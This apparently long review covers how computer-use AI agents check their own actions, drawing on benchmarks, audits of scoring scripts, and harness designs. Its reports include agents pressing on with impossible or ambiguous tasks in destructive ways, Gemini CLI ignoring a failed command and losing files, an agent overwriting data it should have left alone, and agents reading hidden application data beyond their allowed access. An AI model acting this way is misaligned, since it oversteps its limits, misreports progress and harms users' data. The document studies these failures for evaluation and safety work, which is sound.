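Agents do sometimes check well. In the visa task, an applicant had to show funds of $18,000 but had a bank certificate for only $12,000. Opus 4.7 completed all nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall before the final signature and asked the user for a new certificate. When one arrived, the agent noticed that the file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old certificate, so it asked again. The visa portal's warning that it would reject applications without enough money may have helped. The expense portal gave no such warning about a wrong allowance.

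### Which controls go wrong

In a run of several hundred steps, it is hard to find the one click that caused a failure. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on one control at a time. Its 2,910 small web-page tasks cover 97 types of control, and each task takes a person about five seconds.

A program checks the state that the page has accepted. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent must filter the invoice table to show late payments in euros, then press that table's own Apply button. An agent that selects "Late" and "EUR" but never presses Apply fails, although the selections on the screen look right.

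These are average pass rates for six models, for some of the groups of controls:

| Type of control | All ways of seeing the page | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and navigation | 91.6% | 83.1% |
| Choices such as checkboxes | 86.3% | 79.0% |
| Dates and times | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Advanced editors | 61.9% | 46.4% |
| Sliders and other precise settings | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| Drag and drop | 47.7% | 57.4% |

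Drag and drop ranks last, but accounting software has few things to drag. Dates are a bigger concern for office work, since agents failed four in ten date and time tasks when they had only a screenshot, as they would over a remote desktop. Many old business screens are also crowded, and moderate clutter lowered the pass rate by 14.3 percentage points with screenshots alone, but by only 0.2 points when the agent also had an accessibility tree.

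Guan and colleagues then sorted 8,864 failed runs by cause. In 11.6% the agent had not pressed the button that commits the change, or had not confirmed the change. In another 19.9% it lost an open menu, an editing mode or a selection before it could commit. Together these make up almost a third of the failures, and in all of them the agent operated a control but the page never registered the change. In a separate analysis of one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missing commits accounted for 20.0% and lost states for 15.0%. In an editable grid, for example, agents found the correct row but did not enter the editing mode, or did not save the cell in the way the grid requires.

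Of the failed runs, 55.8% ended in a loop of repeated actions. Guan and colleagues treat the loop as a symptom because it occurred at similar rates whatever the underlying cause. An agent that keeps dragging a slider past the right value sees that the value is wrong and has not reported success, but it has no better way to set the value.

The results probably understate the problem of false success, because the test shows a banner as soon as the page reaches the correct state. Ordinary software rarely gives such reliable confirmation. On the other hand, most of the models were small or are now old. On a harder set of 912 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% with screenshots alone, and newer models may do better.

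### When the screen or the instructions change

The screen can change between when an agent looks and when it clicks. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to book a hotel room on a travel site where an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the Close button and clicks there, but the advertisement has moved by then and the click misses. In the published example, the agent noted that the pop-up "keeps reappearing", although its clicks had never closed it.

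This small verification error affects what the agent does next. If the agent believes that the pop-up closed and came back, it makes sense to close it again. If it realises that the click missed, it can try the Escape key or wait for the advertisement to stop. Comparing screenshots from before and after the click would help to tell these cases apart, though a pop-up that closed and reopened could look the same. GPT-5.5 eventually completed the booking in one run by bypassing the visible interface.

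Only six of the 108 tasks contain such moving elements, so the scores are not very stable, but they varied widely between models. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged a partial score of 57.8%, Opus 4.7 averaged 36.1% and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.7%.

Instructions can also change during a run. In another task, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is working, the manager allows a camera that the rules had excluded, and later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An order that followed the rules when the agent filled it in can therefore become wrong, even if every click worked.

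GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row that it should have left alone, while Opus 4.7 preserved that row but missed an approval that arrived late. Verifying only the last action would not have caught either mistake. An agent can check for late approvals by rereading the chat just before finishing and going through the orders again under the latest rules. It can check for overwritten rows by comparing the finished spreadsheet with the original and accounting for every difference.

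### Carrying on when the task is impossible

About 8% of the original OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. These tasks are useful because an agent that cannot conclude that it has failed will also be bad at reporting failure.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call this tendency blind goal-directedness. In *Just Do It!?*, they test for it with BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks in three groups of 30. In one group, the harm becomes visible only in context, such as when a text file turns out to contain a threat. Another group contains ambiguous requests. The third contains requests that contradict themselves or cannot be carried out, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that the system uses as extra memory).

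Across nine models, agents showed the tendency in 80.8% of all tasks and in 87.4% of the contradictory or impossible ones. They completed the unwanted action in only 28.9% of the contradictory or impossible tasks, largely because nearly half of those tasks cannot be completed. But a failed attempt can still do damage. When the partition tool rejected the 20,000 gigabytes, some agents switched to low-level disk commands, and sometimes the virtual machine would no longer start.

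In one of the ambiguous tasks, which is closer to office work, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it, and it deleted all the files. Reading the script first or asking the user which one to run would have prevented this.

The 87.4% is a poor guide to ordinary work. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the better ones had lower rates, such as 70.0% for Claude Opus 4 on the contradictory and impossible tasks. A model did the scoring, and although it agreed with people in 93.75% of judgements, that check covered only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. The figure also measures what agents set out to do rather than what they told the user afterwards.

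Similar behaviour did appear in the June 2026 runs, though nobody had designed the tasks to provoke it. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another saw that the disk had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which left no space, so any later save could have failed. Obstacles like these can show whether the task is still going well, and an agent that only tries to get past them will miss that information.

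### Failures outside the benchmarks

Reports from actual use are scattered, and they give no rates. They are still worth having, because real users lose real files.

In a well-known case from July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, made the same mistake without a graphical interface. A user asked it to move the contents of a project into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the assistant carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the folder's name instead. Each file took that same name and replaced the one before it, so nearly all were lost.

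Listing the parent folder after the first command would have shown that the new folder was missing. This takes one command and less than a second. The later move commands all did what Windows defines them to do, so checking them for error messages would not have been enough.

OpenAI gave examples of another kind in the safety report for Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025. In tests of an early version without safeguards, the agent sent an email to the wrong recipient and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Both actions technically worked. Comparing the saved reminder with the request would have caught the wrong date in time. The same check on the sent email would have come too late, so the agent or the user has to compare the recipient with the request before pressing Send. OpenAI therefore had Operator ask for confirmation before such actions.

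## Defining the required outcome before acting

To confirm a result, an agent has to compare it with a description of the correct result, which people's instructions rarely give in full. For example, "Pay invoice INV-20731" leaves out the currency, the date, and what to do if a colleague has already paid it. It is safer to settle these details before the agent acts.

### From an instruction to checkable statements

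A usable description of the outcome has four parts:

- A precondition must be true before the action. The invoice is unpaid and the accounting period is open.
- A postcondition must be true afterwards if the action worked. The ledger holds a payment of 4,180.00 against the invoice.
- An invariant must stay true throughout. The supplier's bank account number does not change.
- A deadline fixes when the effect should appear. The payment is in tonight's bank file.

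Preconditions are also needed to interpret later evidence. If nobody looked for existing payments first, a correct-looking payment in the ledger might be one that a colleague entered last week. The requirement is therefore *n*₀ = 0 and *n*₁ = 1, where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of payments for the invoice before and after the run. Similarly, nobody can tell whether the bank account number has changed by looking only at the one on file after the run. Somebody has to record these starting values before the agent begins, because it may be impossible to recover them later.

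Without a deadline, no observation could refute the claim that the supplier will receive the money, because the money could still arrive later. Adding "by 17:00 on Thursday" makes the claim testable.

Invariants are harder to write because nobody can list everything an agent might break. It is easier to list what may change (one new payment, the supplier's balance, the day's total) and treat every other difference as a fault. In software verification, this rule is known as a frame condition. Other staff post entries to the same ledger while the agent works, so the rule must be limited to changes made under the agent's login.

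Each statement can then be checked and marked as satisfied, violated or unresolved, as in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that inspects an agent's finished work. There, a run succeeds if every check is satisfied, fails if any is violated, and otherwise remains uncertain. In the paper's example, the task requires notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes proves failure, but proving success requires looking at every slide, so it makes sense to start with the checks most likely to expose a fault.

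### The test oracle problem

Software testers have struggled with this problem for decades. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A test oracle is any means of making that distinction. *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) divides automated oracles into three main kinds, and each has a counterpart in checking an agent's work.

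An implicit oracle judges a result using general knowledge, such as that a program should not crash. It needs no description of the task, but it can miss silent failures, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out. An agent that assumes success because no error appeared is using an implicit oracle, and it would accept a payment of 418.00 even if the task specified a different amount.

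A specified oracle compares the result with a written expected value. This would catch the 418.00, but many systems have no specification or an outdated one. A derived oracle uses other signs of correct behaviour and does not need the exact answer. Last month's payments to the same supplier might make 41,800.00 look suspicious, but they would not help distinguish 4,180.00 from 4,108.00.

Testers can also state how a result should change without knowing the result itself. Metamorphic testing uses this idea. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper from Meta, recommends it because it takes the test designer less work than a full oracle. In the ledger, the agent's entry should raise the day's payment total by exactly 4,180.00, whatever the total was before.

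People may disagree about the correct result. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle (the standard for judging whether its behavior is correct), because the oracle may differ from one engineer or user to another. An accounts clerk may consider a payment done when it is posted, while the supplier considers it done when the money arrives, so the person who delegates the task has to choose between them.

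A language model can help write the description of the required outcome. According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review that separates written specifications from criteria implicit in a model's weights, the important thing is that people can inspect the description. If an agent drafts its list of postconditions before the run, a clerk can correct a wrong supplier number in it, which is not possible if the agent only decides at the end whether the screen looks right.

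### How benchmarks score a final state

Benchmark designers have to define success for every task in advance, so their scoring scripts are a good model for defining an outcome before acting. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, all of which apply to the final state. Agents that reach the same result earn the same score, regardless of which actions they took or in what order.

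Wherever possible, a program reads concrete values from files and application state. Some requirements, such as whether an email suits its context, need judgement, so a model checks them by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. Model judgement accounts for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. XLANG Lab accepts a question only after testing it on correct states and on incorrect states that are easily confused with them. In a validation on 20 tasks, four judge models agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints.

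For some tasks, the lab also checks for side effects, such as missing or damaged user documents, expanded administrator rights, and unexpected programs left running. The results may not affect the completion score, as with the GitLab upload that earned full marks despite the secret key. A company defining its own outcomes should probably count a broken invariant as a failure.

### Checks that are too strict or too lax

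XLANG Lab audits its tasks for checks that reject good work or accept bad work. A coding agent first writes tests for the scoring rules. Two people then complete the task and several AI agents attempt it, which often reveals solutions the designer did not expect.

In one of the lab's examples of a lax check, the task requires the shortest walking route but the script checks only the waypoints, so a driving route would pass. Overly strict checks usually penalise harmless differences in format. In those cases, the lab allows approximate matches, tightens the instruction or removes the task.

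Errors survive even careful audits. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the original OSWorld before its release in 2024. Other organisations still found problems, and the lab fixed more than 300 for the 2025 revision, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Epoch AI then reviewed a version later than that revision and found that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. It considers this rate normal for AI benchmarks. Its examples show several ways for a definition of success to go wrong:

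| Instruction | Scoring rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Show rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month | Requires a time of 12PM on both days | Too strict, since the user gave no time |
| Zoom out "a little bit" from 260% | Accepts any lower zoom level | Too lax, since an impractical 10% passes |
| Calculate a price from a table | Expects 24.93 | Wrong answer, since Epoch AI calculates 25.27 |
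| List unseen films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" | Expects one particular list | Ambiguous, since Epoch AI could not identify the list |

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a scoring script marks successful runs as failures. The study ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 website tasks, and people reviewed every run that the script had failed. In each configuration, between 9 and 14 of these runs had succeeded, and counting them raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to the site that the script missed. The reviewers did not look for wrong results among the runs that had passed, so the correction could only raise the scores. For payments, the number of wrong results that pass matters more than the number of correct results that fail.

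The tasks come from *WebArena* (2023), a test on copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites. *WebArena Verified* describes a later audit of all 812 tasks. The auditors clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired scoring rules that did not match the task, and added checks of the site's stored data for tasks that change something. They also replaced substring matching, which looks for one piece of text inside another and would find 4180 in 41800. The new comparisons account for the data type, so "Jan" and "January" match. For the one agent the auditors tested, false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) fell by about 11%.

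The revision also removes some false passes. The website for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that has to retrieve data but only opens the right page. The original script passed this run because it checked only the page. In the new version, the agent must report the kind of operation it performed and a status, such as success, not found or permission denied.

Many of the new checks examine the requests the browser sent to the site. They no longer depend on the page layout, but some now depend on the route the agent takes. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that created a requested forum post without sending the expected browser request, so the check could not detect the success. For such tasks, the researchers went back to checking the outcome. A postcondition for a payment should likewise describe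 the ledger entry and leave open which menu the agent uses.

A check can also break down. *TimeWarp* (2026), another test of web agents, raises an error when its scoring program malfunctions instead of giving the agent a zero. Distinguishing a broken check from a failed task is just as important in an office. If the ledger query times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and it may pay again if it records the payment as failed.

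### What a benchmark can read and a deployed agent cannot

Benchmark scoring scripts have access that a deployed agent often lacks. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents are supposed to use the self-hosted websites through a browser, while the scoring program directly reads each site's final data and any uploaded files. *WebArena* scripts can query a site's database, call its API or inspect an element of the page. The designers also chose the starting data and know the correct answer.

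In the supplier payment example, the agent may not have access to the ledger table, and nobody has prepared an answer key. A postcondition copied from a benchmark, such as "the payments table contains this row", could therefore be correct but impossible to check. Each postcondition needs a named source of evidence that somebody can access. If there is none, the agent should report that postcondition as unresolved.

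Agents sometimes obtain access to hidden application data for themselves. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 read such data in 16 of 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, mostly from the browser, and it classifies this as unsafe behaviour. Even if the purpose is to verify a result, the system's owner should decide what a checker may read.

### Instructions as formal rules

Some researchers translate the instruction into logic, so that ordinary code can do the checking. *VeriSafe Agent* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that operate phone apps. The system checks before each action because a check afterwards cannot undo a payment or a sent message.

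In their main example, the user asks the agent to reserve restaurant R before 7 pm, or do nothing if it is not available then. A language model, GPT-4o, turns this into three rules, slightly simplified here:

1. name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available = true → Reserve
2. Reserve ∧ success = true → Done
3. name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available ≠ true → Done

The sign ∧ means "and". Everything to the left of an arrow must hold before the step on the right. The first rule gives the reservation's preconditions, and the second gives its postcondition. If the app has not yet shown a value, any condition on that value counts as false. The agent therefore cannot conclude that the restaurant is full just because it has seen no information about availability.

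To catch bad translations, a second model turns the rules back into English and a third compares the result with the instruction. Writing the rules out also lets a human reader spot guesses, such as "today", which the user never said. Read literally, the third rule also ends the task as soon as one time before 7 pm is full, even if another is free.

The checks rely on code that the app's developers add, about five to ten lines for each kind of state. When the agent is about to tap a button, this code intercepts the tap and reports which values the tap would set. If an ordinary action conflicts with a rule, the agent gets a warning but can go ahead by repeating the action. This is allowed because a task done correctly can pass through wrong states, as when an order for three apples first contains one and then two. For critical actions such as Reserve, the system blocks the tap until every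 condition holds.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions across 18 apps. Half matched a recorded sequence of actions, and half had an altered detail that made the sequence wrong. Accuracy ranged from 94.3% to 98.33%. The best version wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct sequences and missed 0.7% of the wrong ones, but it had a prepared list of the conditions likely to matter.

In another test, an agent completed 10 of 25 harder tasks without help. Feedback from the basic version of the system helped it complete nine of the 15 it had failed, and feedback from the best version helped it complete 13. When a language model reviewed the actions instead, its feedback didn't help the agent complete any of them.

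These results are good but depend on conditions an old accounts package would not meet. The researchers had no source code for the commercial apps, so they labelled the screens by hand. The errors in the accuracy test came from edited instructions, which may be easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes. A single wrong rule can also stop a task completely.

Two design choices would also need to change for payments. The agent decides which actions to flag as critical, so an unflagged click on Post would get only a warning. The system also treats two pieces of text as equivalent if their semantic similarity score reaches 0.7. This lets it match "Jan 01" with "January 1st", but it could also accept the wrong supplier if the names are similar, so supplier numbers, amounts and references need exact comparison.

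### The supplier payment as a table

A company can use the same approach without formal logic. Suppose that the approved invoice belongs to supplier number 2217, and that the company sends its bank file at 23:00. The outcome might then look like this:

| Required fact | Expected value | Where evidence could be found | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is unpaid before the run | No payment or draft for INV-20731 | Supplier's payment history | Any existing payment or draft |
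| The payment is to the right supplier | Supplier number 2217 | Stored payment record | Any other number, even with a similar name |
| The amount is right | 4,180.00 in the invoice's currency | Stored payment record | 418.00, or the wrong currency |
| The reference is complete | INV-20731 | Stored payment record | INV-2073, or extra digits from another field |
| There is one posted payment | One entry with the status "posted" | List of payments for the invoice | No entry, two entries, or only a draft |
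| The supplier's bank account has not changed | The number recorded before the run | Supplier record and its change log | A different number, or any change logged under the agent's login |
| The payment goes to the bank | Included in the file sent by 23:00 | Bank file and transmission log | Missing from the file, or no file sent by 23:00 |
| The bank makes the payment | Completed by the end of the next working day | Bank's payment report | A rejection, or no completed payment by the deadline |

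The expected values should come from the approved invoice and the supplier file. If the agent misreads the amount as 4,130.00 and writes that figure in both the form and the table, the check will pass.

The last two rows cover events that happen after the agent's session ends, so the company has to assign those checks to a scheduled program or to a clerk the next morning. The agent can report only that the payment is posted.

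The forbidden side effect is a change to the supplier's bank account number. Every other row in the table could still be satisfied, because the ledger would show the right supplier, amount and reference, and the bank would make the payment, but to someone else's account. This could happen if the invoice came with a forged note about new bank details and the agent updated the supplier record to match. The table includes the change log because comparing the number before and after would not reveal a change if the agent restored the original number after the bank file was sent.

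## Checking each action as it is taken

A table of required facts describes how a run should end. An agent entering a supplier payment may need twenty or more clicks and keystrokes to reach that end state, and a mistake is easiest to undo before the next action builds on it. Checking every action makes the run a closed loop, in which the measured result of each action determines the next.

A fully checked action has five parts. First, the harness confirms that the target is still where the model saw it. It delivers the input or reports that it could not, and then waits for the screen to settle. The model compares the new screen with the change it predicted. It then continues, waits longer, repairs the damage or stops, depending on the result.

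### Stale clicks

In measurements on OSWorld tasks, agents acted a mean of 6.51 seconds after observing the screen. The program keeps running while the model reasons and replies. If a list of unpaid invoices refreshes in that time and a new invoice appears at the top, every row moves down by one. The agent clicks where INV-20731 used to be and selects a different invoice. This is a stale click, one that matches the screenshot but not the current screen. If the model sends several actions in one reply, the screenshot is even older by the time the last one runs.

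The usual remedy is to check the screen again just before clicking. The harness takes a new screenshot and compares the area around the target with the same area in the screenshot the model used. If the two differ, the harness withholds the click and sends the model the new screenshot. The comparison needs no model call, so the time between the new screenshot and the click is short, though the screen can still change during it.

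If the target has only moved, the harness can search for it. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, describe a system that stores successful runs and replays them later. For each click it keeps a small image of the target, and before repeating the click it looks for the same pattern on the current screen. Let *C* be the pixel values of the stored image, *Q* those of an equally large patch of the screen, and *C̄* and *Q̄* their means. The similarity is

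γ = max(0, ⟨*Q* − *Q̄*, *C* − *C̄*⟩ / (‖*Q* − *Q̄*‖ ‖*C* − *C̄*‖))

A score of 1 means that light and dark pixels form exactly the same pattern in both images. EchoPath tries the stored image at sizes from half to double the original. It clicks only if the best match scores at least 0.78 and at least 0.02 more than the next-best location. The second condition reduces the risk of clicking the wrong button when a form has several identical ones.

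In a test with 200 recorded clicks and randomly resized screens, EchoPath accepted 190 matches. All of them were within 10 pixels of the correct point, and 188 were within 2 pixels. It rejected the other 10 mainly because the screen contained near-duplicates of the target, which is a good reason to hold back a click.

The rest of the screen can be wrong even when the button matches. Zhao and colleagues also tested EchoPath on 50 screens that did not suit the stored procedure, taken from a different application where possible. Its check of the starting state accepted 11 of them. In an accounts package, the Post button may look identical in the ledgers of two subsidiaries, so the re-check before Post should also cover the company name, the supplier and the amount.

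### Delivering the input

Keystrokes go to whichever field has the focus, so they have no coordinates to re-check. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution in openJiuwen, an agent framework from Huawei. Every input can specify its target window. The harness tries to bring that window to the front, and if it cannot, it sends nothing and returns a failure mark. A dialog that belongs to the window counts as the window. If the window is in front, the harness sends the input, waits 0.8 seconds, and returns a success mark with a fresh capture of the window.

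The success mark means only that the harness delivered the input to the stated position in the stated window. A basic loop's "OK" confirms less, since it can appear even when a click lands in the wrong program. But the success mark covers only the first of the five stages at which an action can fail, so the model has to judge from the capture whether the control reacted and the application accepted the input.

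The check also covers only the window, not what receives the input inside it. If the cursor is in the Reference field, the harness will type the amount there and report success. Over a remote desktop, a local harness can bring the remote desktop client to the front but cannot tell which remote program will receive the keystrokes. If an input names no window, the harness skips both the check and the capture.

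The harness also limits repeated failures. After the same call fails in the same way three times, the harness adds advice to change approach, and after six failures it refuses the next identical call. Only exact repeats count, so the rule doesn't catch a model that shifts its click by one pixel each time. It also doesn't catch a model that keeps clicking a greyed-out button, because the harness marks each delivered click as a success.

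With Claude Opus 5, the openJiuwen agent scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model and step limit. The harness differs in many ways, so Yu and colleagues also removed the captures, the window check and the marks, and reran 49 tasks in the image editor GIMP and the word processor LibreOffice Writer. The score fell from 49 to 47. Neither failure came from a missing check, and a difference of two tasks is within the normal variation between runs. The way the agent worked changed much more, as the GIMP tasks show:

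| 26 GIMP tasks | With the checks | Without the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 26 | 25 |
| GUI actions | 201 | 226 |
| Separate requests to see the screen | 61 | 195 |
| Model calls | 331 | 513 |
| Estimated cost | baseline | 57% higher |
| Mean time per task | 210 seconds | 206 seconds |

Without automatic captures, the model requested them itself. On the 19 Writer tasks that allow a fair comparison, removing the checks raised the cost by 21% and the time per task from 221 to 269 seconds. For a strong model, the main measured benefit of the automatic checks was faster, cheaper checking. A weaker model that does not request captures might also gain accuracy, but the experiment covered only Opus 5, with one run per configuration.

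### Waiting for the screen to settle

The harness can also take a screenshot too early. If a click takes two seconds to open a form and the harness captures the screen after one, the screenshot shows no change, and the model may treat the click as a miss and click again. The second click lands on whatever part of the form has appeared by then.

A fixed wait such as openJiuwen's 0.8 seconds is simple and adds only 80 seconds to a run of 100 actions. It is probably long enough for a text editor on the same machine, but it may not be for accounting software on a distant server. Raising the wait to three seconds would add almost another four minutes to the run, mostly for actions that don't need the extra time.

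The harness could instead take screen captures until two in a row look the same. It would have to ignore the clock and the blinking cursor, or the screen would never count as settled. A frozen program would also pass this test. Waiting for a particular sign, such as the supplier's name at the top of the form, is more informative, but the agent must predict the sign in advance. If the sign has not appeared by a time limit, the harness would treat the result as unknown.

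### Predicting the effect with VeriGUI

VeriGUI is an agent for phone apps that makes such a prediction at every step. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, built it in two sizes, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each reply from the model has four parts:

1. Think: compare the screen with the last prediction, recall the task and locate the next target. If the prediction failed, look for the cause.
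2. Verify: label the previous action SUCCESS if the screen matches the prediction, and NO_CHANGE if it does not.
3. Act: output the next action, such as a tap at certain coordinates.
4. Expect: describe the change that this action should produce, which becomes the test at the next step.

In one example, the task is to play a sleep track in a relaxation app. The agent waits five seconds and predicts that the track will appear and start playing. The next screenshot still shows the search page. The agent labels the step NO_CHANGE, concludes that the app needed input rather than time, and types the name of the track.

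Training a model to check each action requires examples of failure, and recordings of people using phones contain few labeled ones. Zhang and colleagues created synthetic failures by pairing the screen from before a recorded action with a history stating that the agent had just acted. The correct reply consisted of NO_CHANGE, a diagnosis and a better action. GPT-4o invented the failed actions in fixed proportions: 30% were taps slightly off target, 25% were the wrong kind of action, 20% were aimed at the wrong element, 15% were waits when the app needed input, and 10% were taps on empty space. These synthetic failures made up 30% of the examples in the first training stage, and the rest were ordinary successful steps.

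The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO. The model answered each situation six times, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score for an answer was

*R* = *R*(action) + 0.5 *R*(effect) + 0.5 *R*(verification)

The action part is +1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one. The effect part measures how closely the predicted change resembles a reference description, and is zero if the action is wrong. The verification part is +1 for a correct label, −0.5 for labelling a successful action as failed, and −2 for labelling a failed action as successful.

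These penalties determine how confident the model should be before it reports success. If the previous action worked with probability *p*, the label SUCCESS has an expected reward of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, and NO_CHANGE has an expected reward of (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* = 1 − 1.5*p*. SUCCESS has the higher expected reward only if *p* is above 2/3, whereas with equal penalties the threshold would be 1/2. A threshold of 2/3 is reasonable for tapping through an app but low for posting a payment. By the same calculation, raising it to 95% would require a penalty of −27.5 for a false success. A trained model will not follow these thresholds exactly, but the reward encourages it to.

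To test recovery, the researchers again paired unchanged screens with histories that listed an action as taken. A recovery counts only if the model's next action matches the one in the original recording. The loop rate is the share of cases in which the model repeats the failed action.

| Model | Recovery rate | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGUI-7B | 52.5% | 15.6% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 51.1% | 24.3% |
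| UI-TARS-7B | 45.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the base of VeriGUI-3B | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base of VeriGUI-7B | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.9% | 11.0% |

VeriGUI recovered most often, but in only about half of the cases, and the test used the same kind of failure as its training. UI-TARS-7B and GPT-5.1 repeated actions less often but also matched the recorded action less often. Some of their other actions may have been sensible, since an app usually offers more than one way forward, so the recovery rates are probably somewhat too low for every model.

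Training the smaller model only on successful steps made ordinary steps more accurate but lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%. Adding the synthetic failures raised the recovery rate to 45.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.1%. In a separate comparison of rewards, the recovery rate was 44.9% when only the action was scored, 48.1% with the verification reward added, and 51.1% with the complete reward. Exposure to failures therefore contributed more than the penalties did. Increasing the share of failures among the examples from 30% to 50% brought no further gain and reduced accuracy on ordinary steps.

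Writing out checks and predictions takes time. VeriGUI-7B took 2.40 seconds per step, compared with 1.29 for its base model. The difference was proportionally smaller over a whole task, at 14.6 seconds compared with 11.3, because VeriGUI-7B spent fewer steps in loops. The number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task fell slightly, from 724 to 712.

On AndroidWorld, which tests agents in live phone apps without planted failures, VeriGUI-7B completed 25.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for its base model. Some of that gain must come from learning to use phone apps in general. Checking each step did little for long tasks. In a simulated test, the smaller VeriGUI model completed 33.3% of tasks with up to four steps but 5.6% of those with nine or more.

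### When an unchanged screen misleads

VeriGUI is trained on the assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. The screen stays the same in every synthetic failure and after every wrong action in the simulated tests. In support, Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 1,265 phone-task runs in which timeouts after repeated, ineffective actions caused 72.3% of the failures. The study shows that agents often get stuck repeating ineffective actions, but not that most wrong actions leave the screen unchanged, because an agent can get stuck after an earlier click took it to the wrong page.

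*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that show the assumption failing in both directions. In the first, an agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked beside the 2, and a thin text cursor appeared there, as it should. The model that checked the result missed the cursor, reported no visible change and marked the click as failed. The agent clicked the same spot four times and never reached the formatting command.

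In the second run, the agent had to enter a course in the Wednesday 12:00 slot of a spreadsheet timetable. It selected the content, deleted it and typed the new text. The right text appeared in the right cell, so the check passed. But the deletion had also emptied other cells, and the agent carried on with a damaged timetable.

VeriGUI has no suitable label for the second case. If it predicts only that the course will appear in the cell, the screen matches and the verdict is SUCCESS. To detect other changes, it would also have to predict that nothing else will change, just as a description of the required outcome needs a rule for side effects. If a click opens the wrong page, VeriGUI can only label the mismatch NO_CHANGE, even though the screen changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover unintended navigation, partial changes or crashes.

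Both kinds of error are plausible in the supplier payment. Moving the focus from one field to another may change only a few pixels, and choosing a supplier may fill in the right name but silently reset the currency.

### How well models read a change

All these checks depend on a model comparing screenshots correctly. Pillai and colleagues tested that ability directly in eight models, without a live agent. In one part of their benchmark, Desktop-Delta Bench, a model sees three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart in the same recording, and has to put them back in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot is instead a decoy from another recording, which the model has to exclude without knowing whether a decoy is present.

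The best result on the sets without a decoy was 65.1%, from Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the best on the sets with a decoy was 65.7%. Guessing among the 12 possible answers would give about 8%. Claude Opus 4.8, given the task instruction, spotted the decoy in 97.1% of cases but ordered the two remaining screenshots correctly in only 51.4%, close to what it would have scored by guessing their order. Recognising that a window belongs to another task is evidently much easier than working out which of two views is newer.

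A harness can avoid part of this problem because it can track when it took each screenshot. OpenJiuwen keeps the last three screenshots in view and replaces older ones with a note that the screen may have changed since. On 93 tasks that involve several applications, the agent scored 83.19 points this way, compared with 77.08 with only the latest screenshot and 78.08 with all of them. But Yu and colleagues also switched off the harness's reminders in both comparison runs, so the number of screenshots does not explain the whole difference.

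In the other part of Desktop-Delta Bench, a model sees one frame from just before an action and one from just after it, and has to work out what the action was. The score for each type of action is F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's "drag" answers that really were drags. Recall, *r*, is the share of real drags that the model recognised. Then

F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*)

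Suppose a test contains 100 drags, and a model answers "drag" 60 times and is right 54 times. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.54 and its F1 is about 0.68. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot score well by answering "drag" only in easy cases or by answering it every time.

| Type of action | Best F1 | Best rate for exact details |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 | scored by distance |
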